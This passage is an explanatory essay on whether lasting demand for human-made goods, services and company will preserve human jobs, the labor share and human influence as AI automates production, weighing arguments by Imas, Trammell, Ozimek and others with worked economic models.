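# Preferences for human-made goods, services and relationships as a lasting source of human work and influence

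## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

Some economists expect people to keep paying for certain goods and services because a human makes or provides them, even after machines can do the same work better and more cheaply. If they are right, some human work will remain however much artificial intelligence (AI) improves, because a machine cannot meet the buyer's requirement that a human do the work.

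Chess is the usual example. A computer first beat a reigning world champion in a match in 1997, and a program on an ordinary phone now plays better than any person alive, but people still follow human players. In late November 2026, Gukesh D of India, the world champion, and his challenger, Javokhir Sindarov of Uzbekistan, met in Geneva to play for the title. Euronews covered the match in its culture pages, in *Gen Z grandmasters fight for historic world chess championship crown* (2026). Under the match regulations of FIDE (2026), the International Chess Federation, the prize fund is $2.5 million, a won game normally brings $200,000, and neither player may carry a telephone into the playing area. Spectators also pay to attend, though not to see the strongest chess available. For the tournament that chose the challenger, FIDE sold day tickets and VIP passes that gave holders a chance to play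 a grandmaster.

The claim bears on a larger fear that people will lose their influence over society once machines do all useful work better than they can. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes gradual disempowerment as the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation step by step, without a sudden seizure of power by machines. In this account, people keep these systems roughly in line with human wishes partly by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. People also have influence they don't deliberately exert, because the systems cannot run without them. A state that needs its citizens as taxpayers, workers, officials and soldiers has a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content, whatever its rulers might prefer. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters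 more than voting, and that people overlook it because it has always existed. If AI takes over the work, both kinds of influence weaken. People might stay prosperous but have less say over events (relative disempowerment), or they might struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy (absolute disempowerment).

A lasting demand for human work would slow this process and might stop it. People would keep some tasks however good the machines became, and those tasks would bring them some income and perhaps some bargaining power, though how much of each is disputed.

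### What buyers want when they want a human

A *human-intrinsic good* is a good or service whose value to the buyer depends partly on a human having made or provided it. Unlike a bag of cement, a hand-thrown mug is human-intrinsic if buyers would pay half as much for it on learning that a machine had made it. Philip Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch, uses the word "human-intrinsic" for such products. His example, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), is a concert. He writes that employing human performers is part of what it means to put on a concert, even once robots can play just as perfectly or, if the audience likes, just as imperfectly.

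Buyers of such goods may want different things. Sometimes they want *authorship*, a particular person behind the work. Someone who buys a nurse's memoir of a hospital ward wants an account by a woman who worked there, and would feel cheated to learn that a program had invented her, even if every sentence were the same. The reader never meets the author, and one author can serve a million readers, so authorship is a very different source of jobs from work that takes up a worker's hours for each customer.

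*Presence* takes up people's working hours. A couple hire a band for their wedding because they want people in the room playing for them, even though a playlist is free and has better singers. The band can play only one wedding that evening.

With *care*, the buyer wants somebody who minds how things go. An old man may have a machine that lifts him out of bed more safely than any home helper could and detects pain in his voice. He may still want a visitor who is sorry that he slept badly. He is paying for a feeling in another person, and a machine may not have that feeling even if it responds perfectly to his distress.

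The remaining motive is *status*, the wish to have what others cannot. In his April 2026 essay *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas borrows the critic Dave Hickey's example that nobody buys an Armani suit as a better way to keep warm. A tailor's hours are scarce, so a suit that took many of them sets its wearer apart. But status is less closely tied to human beings than the other motives are, because a buyer who mainly wants to stand out could do so with a house on a natural beach, without involving any worker.

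A single purchase can involve several of these. Someone who books a counter seat at a famous chef's restaurant may be paying for her recipes, her company and the pleasure of telling people about it afterwards.

### Reasons that do not count

Most human work today doesn't depend on any of those motives. People call a plumber because no robot can yet crawl under the sink and find the leak. Forethought's essay ranks this kind of necessity as by far the most important reason wages have remained a large part of income, and fully capable robots would remove it. Similarly, a patient who insists on a human surgeon because she believes humans operate more safely may stop insisting once robots are safer. The argument covers only the demand that remains when machines are plainly better at the work.

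Legal requirements differ from preferences for human work because they keep people in jobs even where no client cares for human company. In a 2026 conversation with Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Imas pointed out that clients pay lawyers partly because the rules require a licensed professional and because somebody has to answer for the work. Trammell replied that he regards such rules, including the customs that reserve the work of judges, jurors and legislators for humans, as transitional, since political arrangements have changed many times and more efficient ones tend to win out. But a law can also reflect a preference for humans. Voters may keep a law that requires a human judge because they think it wrong for a machine to send a person to prison. They express this preference as citizens instead of buyers, and it protects the judge's job only while the law stands.

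People might also keep working because of *comparative advantage*. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing the secretary, because typing takes time she could spend operating. Machines may likewise outperform humans at every task but by more at some than at others, and it can then be more efficient to leave people the tasks where the gap is smallest. Trammell notes that this makes wages rise in the simplest models, but he also thinks wages could fall to zero. This argument doesn't depend on anyone preferring human workers, so it doesn't support the claim about preferences.

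### Testing for the preference

A price can separate these motives. *Willingness to pay* is the most a person would pay for something. A fan who would buy a concert ticket at $40 but not at $41 has a willingness to pay of $40. If the same fan would pay only $25 for an identical show by robots, the $15 difference is the *human premium*, the extra amount a buyer would pay because a human did the work.

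Imas told Patel that economists should measure this job by job. Researchers would describe a service done entirely by machines, then the same service with one task left to a person, and find out how much more people would pay for the second version. Such data do not yet exist across occupations, so nobody can reliably list the jobs in which people would pay more to keep a person involved.

Imas uses the same test to define the *relational sector*, the part of the economy in which human involvement is part of what the buyer pays for. It includes more than the concerts and ballet usually given as examples, and he complains that performers are the wrong comparison. Machines might take over all of a doctor's tasks except delivering the diagnosis and supporting the patient. If patients will pay more to have a person do those things, the doctor's job belongs to the relational sector. Imas includes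 teachers, nurses, therapists, childcare workers, clergy and guides for the same reason.

This breadth makes the relational sector look more solid, since it includes work that many people already do. But it also includes cases like the doctor's, where machines do the tests, the paperwork and the reasoning, and their owners could collect most of the fee. The sector might then account for a large share of all spending while the people working in it received a small share of what was spent there.

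### Terms for the size of the demand

*Marginal utility* is the benefit a person gets from one more unit of something. A first winter coat may keep someone alive, but a tenth adds little. Machines could make coats, cars and gadgets in enormous numbers, while the number of human performers can hardly grow at all. So at some point, one more concert might please people more than doubling everything they own.

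The *income elasticity* of a good or service is the percentage change in spending on it divided by the percentage change in income. Suppose a household's income rises by 10 percent, from $50,000 to $55,000. If its yearly restaurant spending rises by 15 percent, from $5,000 to $5,750, the income elasticity of its restaurant meals is 1.5. If its yearly grocery spending rises by 4 percent, from $6,000 to $6,240, the income elasticity of its groceries is 0.4. The share of income spent on restaurants rises from 10 to about 10.5 percent, while the share spent on groceries falls from 12 to about 11.3 percent. Anything with an elasticity above one takes a growing share of the budget as people get richer, and much of the case for human work depends on whether human-intrinsic goods have an elasticity above one.

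The *labor share* is the fraction of an economy's income that pays for work. The rest goes to owners of capital such as machines, buildings, land and company shares. If a bakery has $100,000 left after buying flour and fuel, and pays $60,000 of that in wages, its labor share is 60 percent. The labor share of the whole United States economy is also roughly 60 percent, and Kulveit and colleagues note that it has stayed steady for over a century.

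### Four meanings of "survive"

Someone who says that human work will survive may mean that some jobs for humans will exist, that those jobs will pay a living wage, that workers will still receive a sizeable labor share, or that the work will give the people who do it some power. These are very different predictions, and the first could easily come true without the others.

On an imaginary island, 1,000 adults have a total income of $100 million a year. Twenty of them own the machines that grow the food, build the houses, run the hospital and patrol the streets. Forty-one others still sell work that people want from a human. One is a popular singer who earns $600,000 a year. The other forty are potters, musicians and storytellers who each earn $10,000 a year, half the $20,000 it costs to live there. Everyone except the owners and the singer depends, wholly or partly, on an allowance from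 the owners.

Human work has survived on the island in the sense that 41 people have paying customers, but 40 of them cannot live on what they earn. Wages total $1 million, a labor share of 1 percent. The workers also have little power. If all 41 went on strike, the island would miss its concerts, but the food supply, the hospital and the police would carry on as before. The owners could cut the allowance without losing anything they need.

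With other numbers, the meanings differ in other ways. If the singer earns $40 million out of the same total, the labor share rises to about 40 percent, although the potters are as poor as before. Trammell warns in his Forethought essay that a few top entertainers could hold up the labor share in this way while typical wages shrink as a fraction of the economy. If instead the island's income grows a hundredfold, to $10 billion, and each of the forty-one earns $100,000, they live comfortably, but the labor share is about 0.04 percent. Because wages can be good even as the labor share vanishes, Trammell treats the two as separate questions. He cares about the share because of what it could mean for inheritance and for who holds influence over the future.

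Power is the hardest of the four to infer from income. Money buys some of it, since a well-paid singer can fund a campaign or buy land. But the influence Kulveit and colleagues have in mind comes from being someone the rest of society cannot do without, and a performer with devoted fans may earn a good income and have very little of that influence.

### Three positions

Imas expects spending and jobs to shift toward the relational sector as machines make ordinary goods cheap, much as they once shifted from farms to factories and then to services. Economists call such a shift *structural change*. Imas grants that the labor share may fall, but he expects it to remain substantial. Trammell thinks the taste for human-intrinsic goods will slow the fall of the labor share but probably not stop it, so that the share approaches zero in the very long run. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with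 influence. They picture a future in which human creators persist in niche markets while AI produces most of the culture and governments stop depending on their citizens. That could happen even if Imas is right about jobs.

Much of the disagreement is about questions that observation can at least partly answer. One is whether buyers pay more when the only difference is that a human did the work, and whether they can tell when a machine did it. Another is whether people would still want human company and care once AI offered a good imitation, or something they liked better. Records show what happened to weavers, telephone operators and chess masters after earlier machines overtook them. It also matters whether the money reaches many workers or a few stars and the companies behind them, and how large a part of the economy such demand could fill. Imas accepts that his forecast depends on the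 answers. He told Patel that the story "doesn't work anymore" if the preference for a human is too weak or holds in too few jobs.

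## The case that spending will shift to work people want humans to do

The optimists' main precedent is American farming. In 1900 about 40 percent of US workers farmed, and today fewer than 2 percent do. Machines let each farmer grow far more, so harvests rose and prices fell. People eat more than they did then, as Imas points out, but there is a limit to how much anyone can eat. Suppose a household earns $100 a week and spends $40 of it on food. If food prices halve, the family might eat a fifth more and still spend only $24, leaving $76 for everything else instead of $60. As this happened across the country, workers left the farms for factories, and later for services.

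Imas expects AI to set off the same sequence. Automation lowers the price of whatever machines can make, which raises people's real incomes. When people can afford more, they start to want different things, and spending and jobs move to the sectors that supply them. He thinks much of what people will want next will come from the relational sector.

That last step has no counterpart in the history of farming. Displaced farmhands found work in factories and shops because no machine could yet do it. Imas accepts this difference and writes that a sector can resist automation either for technical reasons, as services did, or because customers would value it less if machines took over. Only the second kind would last once machines can do everything. The history of farming is good evidence that people buy different things as they get richer, but it isn't evidence that they will want humans to provide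 them.

In his conversation with Patel, Imas traces the dispute to David Ricardo, who first expected the machines of the Industrial Revolution to benefit everyone and later feared they would leave workers unemployed. Ricardo was right that the jobs he knew would disappear, but he did not foresee the new ones. Imas says the employment rate of Americans of prime working age is now the highest on record apart from the peak in 2000. But he adds that people were not certain to spend their savings on services, since they might have bought more machine-made goods instead.

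### How much of the shift comes from getting richer

When a product gets cheaper, its share of spending can fall for two reasons. The price effect is that the same quantity takes up less of the budget. The income effect is that people are now richer, and richer people divide their money differently even at the same prices. Strong income effects could shift spending toward relational work even if it is no harder to automate than other work.

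The economists Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri separated the two effects in a 2021 paper in the journal *Econometrica*. The basic relationship appears in a set of lecture slides by Mestieri, in *Structural Transformation*:

log(shareᵢ / shareⱼ) = α log pᵢ + β log pⱼ + γ log E

The shares are the fractions of total spending, E, that go to two sectors, such as services and food, with prices pᵢ and pⱼ. α and β capture the price effects, and γ captures the income effect. If γ is above zero, the share spent on services rises relative to the share spent on food as people get richer, even at constant prices. For example, suppose that these are the only two sectors, γ is 0.3, and services start with 20 percent of spending. If total spending rises tenfold and prices stay constant, the share spent on services rises to about 33 percent.

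Their full model fits the decline of agriculture, the rise and later fall of manufacturing, and the steady growth of services. They estimate that income effects account for over 75 percent of these shifts and price effects for the rest.

This strongly supports the idea that growing wealth changes what people buy. But the sectors are so broad that "services" includes parcel delivery and payment processing as well as nursery schools, so the estimate cannot show whether people moved toward human contact or only toward things that farms and factories do not make. To address this, Imas cites evidence that the rich spend a larger share of their money on dining out, entertainment and education, and the economist Joachim Hubmer's finding that they favor labor-intensive products in general.

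Imas also wrote a technical note that works the argument out formally. It uses the same type of demand model as Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, which economists call nonhomothetic CES. CES stands for "constant elasticity of substitution", and "nonhomothetic" means that people divide their budgets differently as they get richer. In such a model, the growth of a sector depends on its income elasticity, for which *Some notes on nonhomothetic CES demand* (2025) gives this equation:

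ηᵢ = σ + (1 − σ) × εᵢ / ε̄

Here ηᵢ is the sector's income elasticity, and σ measures how readily buyers switch between sectors when relative prices change. εᵢ measures how strongly richer people favor the sector, and ε̄ is the average of εᵢ across all sectors, weighted by their shares of spending. When σ is below one, a sector's share of spending grows with income if its εᵢ is above ε̄. In effect, Imas claims that relational work has a high ε.

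The equation also implies that the income elasticity of relational work falls as its share of spending grows. If σ is 0.5 and ε is 2 for relational work and 1 for automated goods, the elasticity is about 1.33 when relational work takes 20 percent of spending. It drops to about 1.06 at 80 percent, because relational work then makes up most of the average it is measured against. Its share keeps rising, but more and more slowly.

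### Cost disease as a source of jobs

Changes in prices can also shift spending toward human work. In the 1960s the economists William Baumol and William Bowen studied why the performing arts kept getting more expensive, and their explanation is now called *Baumol's cost disease*. If a tutor gives ten lessons a day and a factory worker makes ten shirts a day, a lesson might cost about as much as a shirt. When new machines let the factory worker make a hundred shirts a day, factory pay rises. Schools must match it or lose their tutors, so a lesson ends up costing as much as ten shirts, though the tutor teaches as before. Economists call this a disease because families and governments pay more each year for the same service.

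If machine-made goods become very cheap while a lesson still takes an hour of a tutor's time, lessons will absorb a growing share of people's spending. Imas treats this as a benefit because that money can support tutors. He credits the point to Saffron Huang, who has written about how an economy transformed by AI could turn out well. In his summary of her view, goods are so cheap that most people spend most of their money on services led by humans, and today's luxuries become ordinary.

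In Baumol's account, however, tutors earn more because factories compete for the same workers. Fully automated factories would not need those workers, so only demand from customers would support tutors' pay, while people who had lost other jobs would be looking for the same work. Even if shirts became so cheap that a lesson cost as much as a thousand of them, tutors could still fall far behind the average income.

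### Why richer people would want a human

The money will reach workers only if customers want humans to do the work, and Imas gives two reasons they would. One comes from the French thinker René Girard, who held that people desire things partly because others desire them. In experiments by Imas and Kristof Madarasz, people would pay roughly twice as much for a product when they knew others would have to go without it. Imas argues that a want based on comparison is hard to satisfy, so it should keep growing with income. He also argues that people see anything AI makes as easy to copy. The other reason, which he gave Patel, is that people value empathy and connection with another person for their own sake.

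Imas thinks total spending is unlikely to collapse even if workers lose their wages, because for that to happen the owners of machines would have to stop wanting more altogether and also stop investing. Demand for relational goods is hard to satisfy, so it gives owners something to spend on after they have enough machine-made goods, although he concedes that they have only so many hours to enjoy them.

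Séb Krier, who writes on AI policy, argues that in most work a firm will replace forty hours of labor with four seconds of machine time if it can, but that this reasoning fails when the customer wants the human labor itself (quoted by Imas in *Someday we will all be artists*). He adds that provenance, the record of who or what made something and how, stays scarce however good copies get. A flawless reproduction of the Mona Lisa, for example, does not make the original any cheaper. Although the painting illustrates the value of provenance, it is a poor example of demand for human work, because its maker is dead and buying it would not employ anyone to paint.

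Photography is a better test, because it took over work that living painters were paid to do. After the daguerreotype, an early form of photograph, became public in 1839, many portrait painters lost their livelihoods, and by the 1850s photography studios in Paris were producing thousands of portraits a year. Painting itself flourished as the Impressionists and their successors turned to what a camera could not record, and Imas believes that more people now make a living from art, broadly defined, than ever before. The profession survived by changing its product, but that did little to help the portrait painters who had lost their work.

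The economist Daniel Susskind describes a wider set of motives behind what he calls *preference limits*, which are limits to automation that arise because people care how a task is done as well as how it turns out. Some motives are aesthetic, as when a visitor to the Sistine Chapel marvels that a man painted the ceiling. Others concern achievement, since a race between robots would draw less interest than one between the best human runners. The rest concern empathy, because people want to be cared for by someone who has feelings.

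Susskind is less confident than Imas that these limits will hold. He doubts that anyone would keep insisting on a human doctor if a machine's diagnoses became far better. Listeners might even come to admire music because a machine composed it. He also warns against confusing what people want with how they have always obtained it. For example, shoppers dealt with a friendly cashier because that was how they paid for groceries, but many turned out to want only a way to pay.

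### Artists and artisans

The objection Imas hears most often is that not everyone is creative enough to be an artist. "You don't need to be Picasso", he answers; you need to be someone whose involvement makes a product feel as if one person made it for another. Most of the lasting jobs he lists, such as fitness instructor and personal chef, involve no art in the usual sense. He also lists some that barely exist yet, such as certifying that a human made something. He regards jobs supervising AI systems as temporary.

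The answer addresses whether people have the talent for the work, but not whether it suits their temperament. A warehouse worker who cannot paint may also dislike looking after strangers all day. Farmhands did not have to be sociable to move into factory work.

A second objection is that factories put most weavers and cabinetmakers out of business, which suggests that buyers did not care much who made their shirts and chairs. Imas replies that those buyers were poor, and few could afford to pay extra for a weaver's shirt when a machine-made one was just as warm at a fraction of the price. He expects spending to shift back toward human-made goods once basic goods are so cheap that price hardly matters, and he calls the decline of the artisans one stage in a longer process.

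If Imas is right that the buyers were poor when handicrafts declined, that decline neither supports nor undermines his argument. The evidence has to come from people who can already buy all the machine-made goods they need. Imas points to billionaires, who buy handmade clothes and hand-prepared food and spend much of their time trying to get their opinions discussed.

### Jobs that machines could already have taken

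Adam Ozimek, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a US research organization, reaches a similar conclusion without a theory of growth. In EIG's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, published in February 2026, he looks at jobs that people still do although the technology to replace them has existed for years. Edwin Votey invented the player piano, which can play music without a pianist, in 1895. Hotels and bars still hire pianists to play in the background, and hardly anyone uses a player piano. Bars also still pay mediocre bands, although recordings of the best musicians cost almost nothing. Ozimek finds the same pattern outside the arts, among waiters in restaurants with ordering tablets, cashiers in shops with self-checkout and travel agents who compete with online booking.

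This evidence has an advantage over a forecast because buyers have long had an automated alternative, but some of the examples are weaker than others. Ozimek says that waiters' work could in theory have been fully automated for over a decade, yet a tablet that takes orders and payments does not carry plates. A self-checkout machine does not help a customer who cannot find the barcode. Some of these workers may still have jobs because the machines do only part of the work, and better robots would end that kind of demand. The pianist is a stronger example because the player piano did the whole musical job. Cashiers are the weakest example, and Susskind uses them to show how readily people give up human contact.

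Ozimek also suggests that the human touch is a *normal good*, meaning that people buy more of it as their incomes rise, though he says that empirical evidence is hard to find. Even if he is right, Imas's argument requires an income elasticity above one, meaning that spending on the human touch rises faster than income. Groceries are also a normal good, but spending on them rises more slowly than income.

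Ozimek does not say that the preference for human work always prevails. Cinemas dismissed their musicians when sound films arrived, and factories now make nearly all furniture, although craft fairs still sell some made by hand.

### What the argument takes for granted

Imas's claim about spending is compatible with a large fall in the labor share. Suppose relational services grow to half of all spending, the people who provide them receive half of what customers pay, and machines do everything else. The labor share would then be 25 percent, less than half of what it is today, though Imas would probably still call that substantial. He also notes that land, energy and computing power may stay scarce and account for much of the income. In later work with Andrew Koh and Shane Legg, he predicts that AI will probably affect wages before employment, in which case healthy job figures would be poor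 evidence that workers were doing well.

He limits the argument mainly to rich countries, where rising incomes can pay for the transition. Many poorer countries earn their income by making commodities for rich ones. If machines in the rich countries take over that production, the poorer countries lose their customers before their own people are wealthy enough to support a large relational sector. Imas told Patel that AI might instead spread quickly and help these countries catch up, and that economists have neglected the question.

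Even in a rich country, falling prices make a household better off only if it still has an income. If a family's pay drops by half while prices drop by 30 percent, it can buy about 29 percent less than before. It would probably give up restaurant meals and piano lessons before food and heating. Spending on human services has a high income elasticity, so it falls sharply when people get poorer, just as it rises when they get richer. For spending to shift toward these services, the gains from automation therefore have to reach most of the population, which will not happen by itself if most people live on wages and the gains go to the owners of machines.

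Ozimek expects demand for the human touch to surge if governments redistribute enough of the gains. He regards redistribution as a political problem, since the growth that caused the inequality would also provide the money to offset it. Jacobs and Imas (2026), in *Economic Policy for AGI*, compare eleven policies for the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI). A Google DeepMind research paper with the same title assesses twenty-four and favors a negative income tax as the central policy. Under such a tax, the state guarantees everyone a minimum income and gradually withdraws it as they earn more. With a guarantee of $16,000 that shrinks by 50 cents for every dollar earned, a musician who made $10,000 would receive another $11,000 from the state. Imas warns that a later government could abolish the payments when people no longer had work to fall back on.

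Ozimek prefers a wage subsidy, which he has proposed with his colleague Ben Glasner, because he thinks people need work as well as income. Suppose customers will pay a guitar teacher $12 an hour, but she will not teach for less than $16. If the state adds $5 an hour, she earns $17 and the lessons go ahead. The subsidy works because customers are already willing to pay most of her wage. If nobody wanted lessons from a human teacher, the state would have to pay her whole wage.

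## The case that the human share of the economy will shrink anyway

In his March 2026 Forethought essay, Trammell accepts that some people will still want a human guitar teacher, but he doubts that what they pay her will amount to much compared with total spending on what machines produce. He begins the essay by conceding a good deal to the other side.

In economists' standard models of automation, once machines can do every task and outnumber people, the owners of the machines collect nearly all the income. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) presents a recent example, in which automation spreads until it covers every task and capital's share of income approaches 100 percent. If machines could never do some tasks, those tasks would instead absorb a growing part of income, as in Baumol's cost disease. An earlier essay by Trammell and Patel also assumed full automation. *Will AI Prove Piketty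 Right?* (Albrecht 2026) summarizes the essay as claiming that labor's share will go to zero and that a global progressive tax on capital is essentially the only way to keep inequality from growing extreme. Trammell now says it is too quick to infer a vanishing labor share from capable robots, because robots cannot supply a concert by human performers.

### How a mild taste for human work could take over the economy

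Trammell describes a person's satisfaction, u, with this formula:

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

In a model where machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction per person and human work only 1, someone who never paid for human work could still get up to 10 of the 11 units available.

In a competitive market, prices are proportional to marginal utilities, because otherwise buyers would gain by buying less of one thing and more of another. Here the marginal utilities are 10e^(−K) for machine-made goods and e^(−L) for human work, and spending on each is its marginal utility times its quantity. If L stays at 1, since the number of workers per person can hardly grow, spending on human work stays at about 0.37. When K is 1, spending on machine-made goods is about 3.68, and labor's share is about 9 percent. At K = 5, spending on machine-made goods falls to 0.34, and labor's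 share is 52 percent. At K = 10, it is below 0.005, and labor's share is about 99 percent.

People in this example have ten times as many machine-made goods as before and spend far less on them. Between K = 5 and K = 10, the quantity doubles, but the benefit of one more unit falls to about 1/150 of its earlier level. The result does not depend on the number 10. Trammell points out that labor's share approaches 100 percent whenever the satisfaction that machine-made goods can give has any ceiling.

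The formula also makes human work a luxury. He calculates that at K = 5, a person with less than about 38 percent of the average income would buy none of it, while an enormously rich person would spend about five-sixths of her budget on it. Imas bases his forecast on this pattern.

Trammell thinks standard models underrate the possibility that human work will keep its value, because they combine everything into a single "output" that people can either consume or turn into machines. In such a model, human work keeps its value only if making machines also requires it. But robots could build more robots without any help while audiences still wanted human singers. Singers' work would then keep its value even as robots became very cheap.

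### Beaches, lawsuits and artificial minds

The example assumes that human work is the only thing in short supply. Trammell lists other scarce things: natural beaches, historical artifacts, cleared flight paths for private jets, patented products, and inventions too new for mass production. Rich people can bid up the price of a beach as easily as a singer's fee, and that money goes to the beach's owner. Such things take only a small part of spending today, as do the performing arts.

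Other goods stay valuable because people use them against each other. Trammell calls them *contest goods*, and his examples include weapons, cybersecurity, marketing and legal services. Suppose two companies in a lawsuit each use ten AI lawyers and then move to twenty. Neither is closer to winning, but a company that went back to ten alone would risk falling behind. If the benefit depends on a company's share of the total, doubling everyone's lawyers halves the value of an additional lawyer, so total spending on them stays the same. This steady spending would keep labor's share below 100 percent but would not drive it to zero.

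Other contests would instead take up a growing or shrinking share of the economy. If extra legal work eventually stops changing verdicts, spending on it will shrink. If the bigger army almost always wins, each country has reason to keep adding machines no matter how many it has, and military spending could come to dominate the economy. Labor's share would then approach zero, unless governments agreed to limit their forces.

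Trammell's third group consists of purposes for which some people would always want more machines. A total utilitarian, someone who wants as much happiness in the universe as possible, might pay to create happy artificial minds and value the billionth as much as the first. Suppose each unit of capital she uses this way is worth 0.01 units of satisfaction to her. She buys ordinary machine-made goods until K is about 7 and puts everything beyond that into new minds. If everyone were like her, labor's share would be about 27 percent at K = 100 and 3.5 percent at K = 1,000.

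Very few people are like her, but Trammell argues that a few could be enough. People whose wants never run out have more reason to save, so in the long run they would own most of the wealth, and the economy would produce what they wanted. Imas told Patel that industrialists have usually made a fortune and then spent it, on things like libraries, and that all of them have died. Trammell replied that heirs and foundations dispersed those fortunes, which might not happen if the owners could live forever. Imas thinks a desire for endless accumulation is unusual, but he had no answer to the suggestion that a few exceptions might own enough to decide the outcome.

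### The customer's time

In Trammell's first formula, a concert is equally enjoyable whatever else is on offer. In life, an evening at a concert is an evening away from something else. The economist Gary Becker pointed out in 1965 that time is often the main cost of consuming a thing, and Trammell builds this into a second formula:

u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^(−K)) + L

L is now the fraction of her time that a person spends on services from humans, and N measures the quality of what machines offer for the rest. Each extra unit of time she spends on the human service gains her 1 and makes her give up N(1 − e^(−K)). Once N(1 − e^(−K)) is greater than 1, time with the human makes her worse off, so she would turn the service down even if it were free. With N at 2, this happens when K passes about 0.7. With N at 0.9 it never happens, because 1 − e^(−K) cannot exceed 1. In that case, machines would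 have to offer something better to displace the human, because adding more machines of the same quality would not be enough.

Trammell says he would pay not to watch most films, and he expects riders who prefer driverless cars to refuse a human driver even if the ride were free. Appetite, physical stamina and room in the house are limited, just as time is. A person who eats a human-cooked dinner has no appetite left for a better one. Trammell also cites a 2026 argument by Yanagimoto that people have fewer children partly because raising a child is about as much fun as it ever was, while other uses of time keep improving.

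The formula overstates the conclusion because it values the tenth hour of human company as much as the first. If the first hours matter most, people will keep some of them, though possibly very few. With √L in place of the final L, for example, a person for whom machine entertainment is worth 1 will spend a quarter of her time on human services. If machine entertainment becomes ten times as good, that share falls to a quarter of one percent, or about two and a half minutes of a sixteen-hour day.

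Some human work also takes up little of the buyer's time. Trammell acknowledges that a pianist can put years of practice into an hour's recital. He is less convinced by the idea that machines could make nearly all of a product and leave a token step to a person, because he doubts that anyone would feel a human touch in a sweater with a single human stitch.

For some services, the person is the whole experience. One reader objected in a comment on the essay that a robot's version of an intimate workshop would be a different thing altogether, rather than a worse workshop, and that almost nobody would choose a future in which they were the only human. The reader is surely right about company in general, but people get most of their company from friends and family, who do not charge for it. Evenings with them also leave less time for paid performers.

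### New things to buy

Trammell's most important objection is that machines will supply new kinds of goods as well as more of the old ones. In his first formula, machine-made goods can never give more than 10 units of satisfaction. If inventors keep raising that ceiling, the formula becomes:

u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

N now stands for the ceiling, which rises as new goods appear, and the marginal utility of machine-made goods is e^(−K/N). If N grows as fast as K, so that K/N stays at 1, and L is 1 as before, then one more unit of either kind is worth the same, about 0.37, and labor's share is 1/(1 + K). That share is 10 percent when K is 9 and 1 percent when K is 99. If people had invented no new goods for the machines to make, so that N stayed at 9 while K rose to 99, labor's share would have risen from 10 percent to more than 99 percent.

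Trammell imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000. They see that people could produce more and more horses, cheese and yurts but would eventually tire of them, whereas a song would always need a singer. They conclude that singers will one day earn nearly all the income. After a thousand years of growth, singers earn almost none of it, because people spend their money on new goods such as cars and smartphones, and most would rather have their first car than twice as many horses.

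The Mongolian story shows that a fixed supply and a lasting appeal were not enough to make singers a large part of the economy. It does not show that workers as a whole lose when new goods appear, since for most of those thousand years the new goods needed workers too. Singers are also a narrow group, and Imas would also count teachers and nurses. Trammell argues that teaching and nursing have survived because machines have not been able to do them. Their history is therefore little evidence of what people will choose when machines can.

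His other case is Coca-Cola. The company can set the supply of its original drink at the most profitable level, an advantage that workers lack because they compete with each other. Americans also drink many times more soda per person than they did a century ago. Yet the original drink's share of US soda sales fell from over 50 percent in 1940 to under 20 percent today, as rivals introduced new sodas rather than copies of old ones. Many people are loyal to the original, but too few to prevent this decline. Trammell also compares the Mona Lisa, which might be worth $900 million based on an old insurance valuation, with *The Da Vinci Code*, which took in more than that at cinemas after adjusting for inflation.

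Jaravel (2017), in *Unequal gains from product innovations*, offers evidence that companies bring out more new products of a given type when demand for that type rises, and that variety has grown faster in what richer households buy. So if people became rich and bored with existing goods, companies would have a strong incentive to invent better ones. But the same incentive applies to human services, and people may well think up new kinds of performance or teaching. Trammell grants this but argues that the possibilities are far narrower, because a new human service is limited to what humans can do.

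Trammell also has to assume that invention keeps up. If N reached only 10 by the time K was 99, spending on existing machine-made goods would collapse and labor's share would return to about 99 percent. He expects people to respond by moving machines from production into research, where the returns would then be higher. Spending on machine-run research would replace any lost spending on finished goods. In the United States, research and development has grown from under 1 percent of the economy before 1950 to 3.5 percent today. For the shift to research to keep labor's share down, satisfaction has to keep rising at a fairly steady rate with each doubling of capital. If the gain from each doubling dwindled toward nothing, labor's share would recover. Nobody knows which will happen, because it depends on goods that do not exist yet.

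Trammell admits that humans might be an exception. People spend more in total to watch humans play chess than to watch programs play, and he finds it conceivable that even a quintillion-dollar effort would not produce entertainment that people preferred to watching Lionel Messi or Magnus Carlsen.

### What happened as Americans got richer

The United States since 1950 offers a partial test, because Americans became much richer while machines became much cheaper. Hubmer (2023), in *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, combined household spending surveys with tables that trace each product back through its suppliers to estimate what share of each dollar spent becomes pay for workers anywhere along the supply chain. In his 2018 working paper of the same title, that share is 6 to 8 percentage points higher for a household near the top of the income scale than for one near the bottom.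 If nothing else had changed, growth would therefore have raised the labor share.

It fell by 6.6 points between 1950 and 2007. Hubmer's model reproduces 5 points of that fall and divides it among three causes:

| Cause | 1950–1982 | 1982–2007 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising incomes shift spending to labor-intensive products | +4.2 | +3.5 | +7.7 |
| Producers replace workers with cheaper machines | −3.6 | −8.0 | −11.6 |
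| Consumers switch to products that have become cheaper | −0.1 | −1.0 | −1.1 |

Until the early 1980s, buyers' shift toward labor-intensive products roughly offset the effect of cheaper equipment. Then equipment prices began to fall about twice as fast, at around 6 percent a year, and workers' share of the income from nearly every kind of product fell. Buyers were still shifting toward labor-intensive products, but too slowly to make up for it.

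People do not necessarily want a human to make the labor-intensive products they buy. Hubmer's 2023 supplement to the published paper shows that about 66 cents of each dollar spent on arts, entertainment and recreation goes to workers, the same as in the branch of manufacturing that includes cars and electronics. Someone who buys a more expensive car supports many jobs without caring whether a person or a robot welded it. Hubmer's results show that richer people's spending has favored workers, but not whether it would still do so if robots made the cars.

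Economists also argue about how far the labor share has fallen. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) cites US government figures of 67.8 percent for 1987 and 58.4 percent for 2019. Imas told Patel that changes in accounting might explain the whole decline. In 2018, Hubmer read the research as showing that economists agreed the share had fallen but disagreed about how much.

### Are today's rich a guide to the future?

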